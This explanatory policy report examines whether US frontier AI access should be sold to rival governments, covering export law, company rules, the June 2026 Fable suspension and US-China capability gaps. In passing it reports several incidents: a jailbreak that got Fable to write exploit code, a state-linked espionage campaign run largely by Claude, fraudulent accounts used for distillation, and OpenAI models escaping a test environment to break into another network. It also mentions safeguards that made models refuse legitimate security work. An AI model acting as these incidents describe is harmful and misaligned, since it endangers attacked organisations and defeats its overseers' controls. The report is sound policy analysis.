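# Should access to frontier AI models be sold to rival governments?

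## What is being sold, and to whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models and sell access to customers around the world. Most of the leading companies are in the United States. Officials, politicians and the companies disagree about whether to sell to strategic rivals, meaning states that the seller's government treats as adversaries, or companies with ties to such states. For American sellers, the main case is China. The Gulf states are the main disputed intermediate case, because they are partners of the United States and also have ties to China.

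In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms that Washington links to the Chinese military. In June, OpenAI had suspended users affiliated with Alibaba after it detected suspected distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of another. The sales broke no law. US law had left most of the decision to the sellers, and their policies differed. Anthropic, another large American developer, bars Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries from its advanced models.

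The list takes its name from a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, which requires the Pentagon to name "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the original list as a "name and shame" tool. Congress has since added restrictions. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew procurement contracts with a listed company, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy goods or services that include a listed company's products, with an exception for components. Both bans apply only to Pentagon purchases, so they do not stop an American company from selling to Alibaba.

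### Four forms of sale

Training a model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful answers. The file that holds the weights is the trained model, and anyone who has it and enough suitable chips can run it. Training and running a model both require processing power, called compute, which comes mostly from specialised AI chips in data centres. A seller can offer a foreign buyer the model's answers, a copy of the model under the seller's control, time on the chips, or the file of weights.

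| Form of sale | Who holds the model | What the seller can see | Can the seller undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | The seller, on its own servers | Requests, answers and account details | Yes for future use; the buyer keeps the answers it already has |
| Hosted deployment | The seller controls the weights, but the machines may stand in the buyer's country | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes only the volume of use | Usually, unless the host government seizes the machines |
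| Rented compute | The buyer, who runs its own model on the provider's chips | Chips, hours and payments, normally not the content | Yes for future use; the buyer keeps any model it has trained |
| Model weights | The buyer | Nothing, unless the buyer reports it | No |

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send requests to a model and receive answers. The model stays on the seller's servers, so the seller can log requests, refuse some of them and close the customer's account. Governments can also order sellers to cut off access. In June 2026 a US order barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, including access from Singapore, which is not a US adversary. A member of Singapore's parliament asked how far behind the frontier it would be acceptable for the country to fall. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information replied that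 access was helpful for specific purposes such as advanced research (MDDI, 2026).

A company that sells API access sees the text of each request but partly takes the customer's identity on trust. Its control over the servers is less useful when it does not know who the customer is. In June 2026, Anthropic told Congress it believed Alibaba had created around 25,000 fraudulent accounts to use Anthropic's Claude model.

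Hosted deployments suit governments and banks that do not want their queries to cross a border. The model runs inside the customer's country, or on hardware reserved for that customer, while the seller or its cloud partner operates the system and keeps the weights encrypted. The seller can stop updates, withdraw its staff and revoke the keys that unlock the model. But the machines are under another government's jurisdiction. If that government broke the contract and seized them, only the encryption and the chips that hold the keys would protect the weights.

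A customer who rents compute pays a cloud company for time on chips in a data centre elsewhere and uses them to train or run its own model, so no American model is involved. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China gets round US chip controls in this way. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, normally releases a major model every six months and expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its computing abroad. The forecast is the company's own and comes through unnamed sources, but if it is roughly right, a large part of Moonshot's pace depends on chips it rents abroad.

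Selling the weights is the only kind of sale that a seller cannot reverse. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The buyer can copy the file, run it without a network connection, and train it further to remove the refusals its developer built in. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, including a rival's army, so they have no buyer to vet.

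### Three kinds of buyer

The simplest buyer to classify is a rival government's own ministry, army or intelligence service. A sale to one of these gives the state direct use of the model. OpenAI does not allow direct access from within China, so a Chinese ministry has no ordinary way to open an account with it. Most of the debate, however, is about sales to companies.

A company in the rival state may want a model only for customer service, but the worry is what its government can demand of it. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017, obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help, and Article 28 provides for up to 15 days' detention for people who obstruct them. The extent of the duty is less clear than critics of China sometimes suggest, because Article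 7 limits it to help "in accordance with the law". A company relying on that limit would have to do so in courts led by the Communist Party. The law shows that the state could ask a company to share its access to a model, but it isn't evidence that the state has done so.

China also has a policy of civil-military fusion, which US documents usually call military-civil fusion. Under Xi Jinping it became a national strategy for moving technology, people and money between civilian industry and the armed forces. It works through funding programmes, special zones and licences more than through any single command. Under Section 1260H, a company can qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor" if it is affiliated with certain government bodies, receives state assistance linked to military planning, is located in a fusion enterprise zone, or holds a licence for military production.

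The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the Pentagon's brief reasons for listing Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon links Alibaba and Baidu indirectly to the commission that manages China's state-owned enterprises, and calls both contributors to military-civil fusion because of an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It lists Tencent only for an indirect affiliation with the People's Liberation Army and makes no finding about fusion. *Updated Pentagon List Targets China’s Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD, treats listing as proof of support for the fusion programme, which goes further than the Pentagon's stated reasons for Tencent.

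None of the three entries describes a contract, a weapon or a service to the army. The industry ministry regulates China's whole telecommunications and internet sector, so an affiliation with it is weak evidence that a particular firm would pass a model to soldiers. Alibaba denies any military ties and is suing to be removed from the list. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, reported that a federal judge sided with it on 26 October over a rule that had caused it to lose its Washington lobbyists, but left the listing in place. In August an appeals court found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that the unclassified record did not support its designation as a contributor to China's defence industry, and sent the case back. The list shows whom the Pentagon suspects, but a seller needs better evidence to judge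 what a customer will do with a model.

A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary operates under Singaporean law and can sign contracts that its mainland parent cannot, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) explains. But its owners, and often some of its staff, remain within Beijing's reach, so a Singapore office does not by itself free the company from its pressure. Fortune (2026) quoted a supplier to Chinese companies as saying that researchers at some of them cannot leave China without telling the government, which is why those companies need a Singapore office with local employees.

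The remaining type of buyer is a partner state with ties to the rival. The seller's government doesn't object to the partner's own use of the model, but fears that the partner might let the rival's companies use its data centres, employ engineers who also work for those companies, or trade access for something else it wants. The terms of the deal matter more here than the buyer's identity, since the same Gulf data centre could be a safe customer under strict inspection but could let the rival use the model without it.

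### Who counts as a rival in US law

US law has several lists of unfriendly states, each with its own purpose. The most important for AI technology exports comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sorts countries into groups. Group A includes members of arms-control arrangements and other partners. Group D includes countries that raise concerns about national security, nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, or missile technology, or that are under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries make up Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. US chip controls have used D:5, together with Macau, to mark the destinations of greatest concern.

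D:5 is a rough proxy for rivalry. BIS takes it from the State Department's list of embargoed countries, which prevails where the two conflict. Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* describes an embargo as a policy of denying licences for defence trade with a country. The United States imposes embargoes for many reasons, including civil war, so D:5 includes Haiti and the Central African Republic as well as China, although neither of the first two competes with the United States in AI. Membership also changes with diplomacy. The White House announced the end of the embargo on Cambodia in October 2025, and BIS (2026) removed Cambodia from D:5 the following February.

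The Gulf states fall outside D:5, but BIS does not treat them alike. Saudi Arabia and Qatar remain in Group D under other headings. The United Arab Emirates is now in Group A, but only BIS-approved entities there can use Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception that lets exporters ship some controlled goods without a licence. Countries in Group A can still face strict controls. Singapore is in the group, yet CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026) reported in November that new US rules require companies in Singapore and four other countries to apply for licences covering advanced chips.

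A separate Commerce Department regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists as "foreign adversaries" China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The designation applies "solely" to one executive order and the rules under it, which concern foreign information technology coming into the United States. It does not ban American sales to those on the list. Google, for example, offers its AI services in Hong Kong, which is listed as part of China. The Justice Department's list for transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data, in eCFR's *Determination of Countries of Concern*, names the same five countries and Venezuela.

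### The case for selling and the case against

Supporters of sales cite revenue, dependence and engagement. Sales abroad help pay for the chips and research behind the next model, and American AI firms see the Asia-Pacific region as a large market that they have barely entered. Customers who build products on an American model must rebuild them if access ends, which gives Washington some leverage. Their use of the model also takes business away from the rival's own developers. Engagement lets the seller watch how the customer uses the model. OpenAI defends sales to some Chinese-owned companies by saying it makes them only in countries where it can apply safeguards and monitor misuse. But the seller's own government can weaken the argument from dependence by restricting access. Fortune (2026) reported that after the June order against foreign access, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a new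 open model and advertised it as an alternative to frontier models that "can suddenly become unavailable". Z.ai's shares rose more than 30 per cent in a day, though the new model itself may explain some of that.

Opponents answer that the buyer gains more than the seller earns. The rival's engineers work faster with a better model, and its developers can use the model's answers to improve their own models. Military use is hard to exclude, since a model that writes warehouse software for a retailer can write logistics software for an army, and the seller sees only the account that sent the request. The seller has less control the closer a sale comes to handing over the weights, and none once the buyer has them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official in the Biden administration, argues that the most advanced models should not go to companies based in China, whatever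 country they connect from. The House Select Committee on the CCP complains that gaps in policy and enforcement have kept the United States from fully exploiting China's reliance on foreign cloud computing. Supporters of sales want to build up that kind of reliance so that Washington can threaten to end it, while the committee thinks it already exists and should be used now.

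## Who may buy model access today

US export law mostly does not cover API access, so in most cases sellers decide through their terms who can use an American model. Sanctions and a few narrower rules limit what sellers can allow. In June 2026 the government also showed that it could cut off foreign users with a few hours' notice.

### Why API access is mostly not an export

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information someone needs to make or use a controlled item. A company exports when it sends one of these out of the country. It also makes a "deemed export" when it releases technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which BIS treats as a shipment to the person's home country. For a seller of API access, the legal question is whether a customer who sends a prompt and gets an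 answer has received any of the model's technology.

Selling access to a model is usually not considered an export, because the customer sees only the model's answers, never the weights, architecture or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security has classed cloud computing as a service outside the Export Administration Regulations, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes from these precedents that it would be "a considerable stretch" to call a prompt and its reply a release. Handing over the weights would probably be a release.

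The government would likely reply that a customer can train a rival model on enough answers, a process called distillation, so selling answers might amount to handing over the model slowly. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make API access one. The analogy holds as long as both processes are slow and inefficient. It is weaker if distillation is cheap and Chinese developers do it routinely, a factual question that the 2016 rule did not address.

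Frontier models can probably produce information that US law already controls, according to an article in Just Security, a law and security journal. A user in a restricted country could, for example, ask for missile guidance code or a radar design. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that the model's answer could itself count as "technology". On that theory, a seller needs no licence to open an account for a foreign customer but may break the law if the model gives that customer such an answer.

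### What each list forbids

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sets the strictest limits. It freezes the property of named people and companies, and forbids Americans to deal with them or with any company they own by half or more. OFAC acts mostly under a 1977 emergency-powers law that covers transactions in general, so it does not have to show that a sale transferred any technology. Its embargoes ban most services to countries such as Iran and North Korea, and its Russia sanctions cover some cloud services. Congress has limited this power by protecting "informational materials", and a seller could argue that a model's answers qualify.

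| List or rule | Agency | What it forbids without a licence | Effect on an ordinary API sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked persons and country embargoes | Treasury (OFAC) | Nearly all dealings, including services | Forbids it |
| Entity List | Commerce (BIS) | Sending listed parties goods, software or technology under the EAR | Little, while API use counts as a service |
| Military-intelligence rule | Commerce (BIS) | Knowing support for the military-intelligence bodies of China, Russia and some other states | Forbids it, if the seller knows who the customer is |
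| Section 1260H list | Pentagon | Pentagon contracts with listed companies (no licence system) | None |

The Entity List names foreign companies and institutes that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. An exporter needs a licence to send them any item subject to the EAR, and BIS often refuses. But the requirement covers items, so it mostly doesn't apply to services. Z.ai, the Chinese developer whose shares jumped after the June order, has been on the list since January 2025. An American company would need a licence to ship Z.ai a chip but, on the usual reading of the law, not to sell it a model's answers.

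The military-intelligence rule does cover services, because it restricts what Americans do as well as what they ship. It is weak because it depends on what the seller knows, and an intelligence unit that signs up through a front company looks much like any other small business.

The 1260H list restricts only the Pentagon's own purchases. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Republican members of Congress sent a letter asking the Pentagon to add DeepSeek and 16 other companies to the list, with the aim of restricting its contracts with them. If the Pentagon agreed, DeepSeek could not sell to the US military, but American companies could still sell to DeepSeek.

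Chip rules are much tighter than the rules on model access. Since November 2023, BIS has required licences for advanced chips that go to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule applies to these companies worldwide, according to a client note on Mondaq, a legal news site. A supplier therefore needs a licence to deliver an advanced chip to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, but OpenAI doesn't need one to sell that subsidiary access to a model that runs on such chips.

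### The companies' own rules

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries they serve, and none of the lists includes mainland China. OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024. According to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025), Chinese programmers were unconcerned and switched to open models, which at the time were mostly from Meta, another American company.

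OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have different rules for Chinese-owned customers outside China. OpenAI and Google go mainly by where the customer is, and both accept some Chinese-owned companies outside the mainland. Anthropic also considers who owns the customer. In September 2025 it stopped selling to groups more than half owned by Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean entities. Financial Times' *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* (2025) called this the first such policy by an American AI company. An Anthropic executive told the newspaper that the aim was to limit Beijing's ability to use the company's technology for military and intelligence purposes. Anthropic gives up revenue under this policy that OpenAI and Google can still earn.

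OpenAI and Google may accept a Singapore firm wholly owned by a parent company in Hangzhou, but Anthropic will not. If the parent sold 55 per cent of the shares to Singaporean investors, the firm would pass a majority-ownership test, even though a 45 per cent shareholder often has a large say in how a company is run. A location test is even easier to get round, because a subsidiary can buy access in Singapore and let colleagues in China use it. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Google conceded that geographical restrictions cannot stop sophisticated users.

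### Sales to Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore

The companies' disagreement matters most in Singapore, where US sellers and Chinese buyers now both operate. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both opened applied AI labs there within a year, while Tencent had increased its investment. In July 2026, the Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google supply the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The finding revealed no breach of either company's rules, and both companies defended the sales.

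The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) quotes OpenAI as telling the newspaper that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". This defence depends on OpenAI being able to monitor these customers. Its June suspension of users affiliated with Alibaba, whom it reported to the US government, is some evidence that it can. But the users had already collected answers by then, and OpenAI disclosed the suspension after the newspaper contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*.

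If Anthropic's account to Congress is right, its ban has not kept Alibaba out either, because Alibaba got in through 25,000 fraudulent accounts. In early July, Anthropic announced further measures to close loopholes that Chinese firms had used. A ban does turn away Chinese companies that follow the rules, which is probably most of them. But a company determined to get in will use false names, and the seller then knows less about it than OpenAI knew about its Alibaba accounts. The evidence so far is two companies' reports about one customer, so it can't show which policy lets through more misuse.

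In Washington the finding revived the argument over whether model access should have controls like those on chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained that the White House talks about beating China in AI but leaves out export controls, which McGuire considers the most effective way to do it. The Commerce Department had lifted its controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on 30 June, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a published rule. Il Sole 24 Ore and The News International overstated the law on 10 July when both described US rules as restricting all three models.

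On 3 August, five Democratic U.S. senators wrote to the administration about model access (U.S. Senate, 2026). None of their nine sets of questions concerned sales to Chinese subsidiaries. They were more worried that Washington was making American models too hard to get.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Commerce has used export law to cut off API access to named models, but it did not single out China. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer of the safeguards that stop users from getting help with cyberattacks.

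At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered its own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told the Financial Times it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

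The reason for the order came out over the following days. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order kept foreigners from doing with Fable what they could already do with a Chinese model.

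Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, gave the administration's case in July, saying that the curbs were meant to prevent cyberattacks on the critical infrastructure of the United States and its allies (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). The order did not cover OpenAI's models, although they had shown comparable abilities, and the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, but officials denied any connection.

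Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. It has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. McGuire pointed out on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the Biden administration had also regulated model exports, under a rule that the Trump administration does not enforce. The June control was new in that it applied to two named models and covered their users as well as their weights.

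Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce had relied partly on the EAR section about military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, which is an odd basis for barring civilian users such as a hospital in France. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses Fable or Mythos would serve. It also invoked a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The Harvard Law Review essay is more doubtful, arguing that if using a model is not a "release", Commerce had no power to bar foreign nationals inside the United States.

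In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case for the government. Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a cautious official who fears a dangerous jailbreak will stop access first and settle the technical merits later. That is a reasonable defence of the speed of the suspension, but it assumes that access is an export, which is the point in dispute. If API access is an export, all American companies, not only Anthropic, need licences to sell it to anyone on the Entity List, including Z.ai. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that cloud access to a model is not a release and that a model's answers may be protected informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably removed much of the pressure for a quick ruling.

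Commerce lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to the letter quoted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the number at more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed off until Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and users got it back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests.

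Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that when Commerce withdrew the licence requirement, it relied on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious use of the two models and work with the government on how it releases future ones. Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Washington could therefore send a letter that again cut off foreign customers who had returned to Fable in July.

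### How foreign customers and allies reacted

The European Commission had gained access to Anthropic's latest models shortly before the order. It said it was assessing what the order meant for EU citizens, and that the models were both useful for cyberdefence and a security concern. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Financial Times that export control was the wrong tool because it cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to use the models to defend themselves. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, reached a similar view, describing angry Europeans and Chinese competitors gaining ground.

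How much business moved to Chinese models is harder to establish. The senators wrote that the share price of an unnamed Chinese developer on the Entity List, almost certainly Z.ai, roughly doubled after the suspension, but share prices reflect investors' expectations, not customers' purchases. The senators had a better example from July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. The company used a Chinese model to investigate because the sellers' own safeguards made American models refuse the security work, even though no export order was in force. This suggests that foreign buyers who want a dependable model will consider what it refuses to do as well as whether Washington might cut off access.

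The order also created work for American companies with foreign staff. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the international law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every internal tool and automated agent that might send requests to a restricted model, and to check whether foreign employees or contractors could reach the model through them. A control based on where the customer is headquartered, like the chip rule, would spare most of these companies that search. Unlike the June order, it would not cover Chinese citizens who work for American firms, but it would fit a policy against rival states more closely than a ban on all foreigners.

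### Who gets the newest models first

Until June, the developers chose their own early users. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a cyberdefence programme with about 200 member firms, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government test new models before release. The review was voluntary, and the order gave the government no power to block a model.

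The practice soon went further. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would first offer a preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, described this as an agreement to let the administration screen users. In mid-July two unnamed sources told CNBC that the government was now dictating which companies could have the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source also said that Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the administration launched that week to find and fix software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving early users.

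A White House official denied this and told CNBC that companies decide the timing and scope of their releases. The denial is hard to reconcile with the events of late June, when Lutnick authorised Mythos's return by letter and OpenAI announced that its partners had government approval. It is less certain that the same screening became permanent, because that part of the report relies on unnamed sources. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, thought the United States was already too slow. He wrote that "this is how you lose the AI race" after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 17 July and largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6.

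When Mythos returned, the first approvals went to organisations in the United States. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still working with the government to restore access for its international Glasswing partners, which it had already vetted for defensive work. An allied bank or ministry that wants a powerful model early may now need Washington's consent as well as the seller's, and there is no published standard for getting Washington's approval.

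The five senators asked the administration for such a standard. They wanted to know which legal powers the administration would use against foreign nationals inside the United States, how a company could appeal, and how officials would avoid cutting off allies. They gave it 30 days to answer and argued that a lasting system needs a law from Congress. Anthropic has asked for a similar law, which would create a process for the government to block unsafe releases under clear rules that apply equally to every developer.

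## What a rival state gains by using the models

A government that gets access to an American model benefits only where that model outperforms the ones it can already run. China may gain little, because Chinese developers publish strong models that any ministry can download. How much it would gain depends on how far Chinese models are behind and whether the difference matters for a given job.

### How far behind Chinese models are

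On 1 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). Using a method from exam statistics, CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each test task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and compares the dates when American and Chinese models reached the same ability.

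CAISI scores models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them use private tasks, which are harder for developers to train on. CAISI also ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers and reproduced one of the company's published scores, so a faulty setup probably does not explain the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an essay comparing public and private benchmarks, likewise found that public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

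The gap was smaller by the summer. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. In hacking it matched an Anthropic model from February. On average, it therefore lagged by six months overall and four in hacking, but the gap varied widely between subjects. The table gives CAISI's scores, in per cent, for GLM-5.2 and two American models.

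| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known software flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21 | 41 | 57 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39 | 71 | 66 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 42 | 78 | 80 |
| Hard science problems (FrontierScience) | 75 | 79 | 83 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| Advanced school mathematics (SMT) | 98 | 99 | 95 |

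The science and mathematics scores are close partly because several of these tests have become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. On long technical tasks, where the tests are still hard, the American models are far ahead.

The research group Epoch AI measures the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it counts how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does on that day. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones, had trailed closed models by four months on average since January 2026.

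A gap measured in months can miss a sudden improvement in American models. Epoch AI measures how long ago American models were as good as the Chinese model is now, so the lag doesn't change on the day an American company releases a much better model, even though a buyer could then gain more from access. In early 2026 the lag was four months, but the average difference in scores was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart.

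Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in mid-July, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, the work of building the visible part of a website. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) described the release as a shock to officials who had taken comfort in a Chinese lag of six to 12 months. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimated that the gap between Chinese and American models had shrunk to about three to five months. Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow to weeks.

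Other results were less impressive. On the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark, K3 scored about 39 per cent, while some American models scored close to 90, according to The Decoder. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that an early, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index put the model exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

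Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October. A few per cent can be a large lead if the scale places the top models close together. K3 led Fable 5 in front-end coding by 1,679 points to 1,631, also about 3 per cent, and The Decoder called this a wide margin.

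A fair estimate of American models' lead over a rival state's in general ability in mid-2026 is four to eight months, with a wider gap on the hardest mathematics and hacking tasks. A rival state with continuous access to American models would have that head start over its own models for as long as the access lasted.

### Cyber operations

A rival state would probably gain most from a frontier model in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test in July by the American office and Britain's AI Security Institute. They gave K3, a Chinese model, 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser and asked it to build attacks from them. K3 scored 32 per cent. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average of 76 per cent for the top American models.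 K3 never gained full control of a target, while the strongest American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The two institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can already break into a small, badly defended network by itself. The simulation had no defenders or alarms, so the results are weaker evidence about well-protected targets. K3's overall cyber score is less certain than the other models' scores because it rests on a single benchmark.

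A customer with an ordinary account could not use all of this advantage. To measure the American models' full ability, the testers turned off the models' system-level safeguards, which are external filters that block dangerous requests. Public versions have these filters on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-building tasks CAISI used to test its willingness. A Chinese hacking unit can run K3 or GLM-5.2 privately on its own machines.

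Chinese models are also much cheaper to run. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A unit that attacks thousands of weak targets may do better with a cheap model, and would want the best one only for difficult targets.

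At least one group has preferred an American model despite the filters and logs. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it confidently linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to the summary in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, and people stepped in at a few decisions. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

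The incentive to use an American model was stronger then than by the following summer. The British institute found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by six to ten months through most of 2025, and by four to seven months by mid-2026. But it warned that this did not show whether open models would soon match the large jump that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview made in April. Lyptus Research separately estimated the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder, and found that the length of hacking tasks that models can manage had been doubling about that often. If both figures hold, a state limited to open models can automate tasks about half as long as those the best closed models can handle.

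While the newest hacking abilities exist only in closed models, companies and governments with access have time to find and repair their own weaknesses. They would lose that time if a rival state could use the same model, without its filters, on the day of its release. They would lose less if the state were sold the filtered version, but how much less depends on how well the filters work.

### Intelligence analysis

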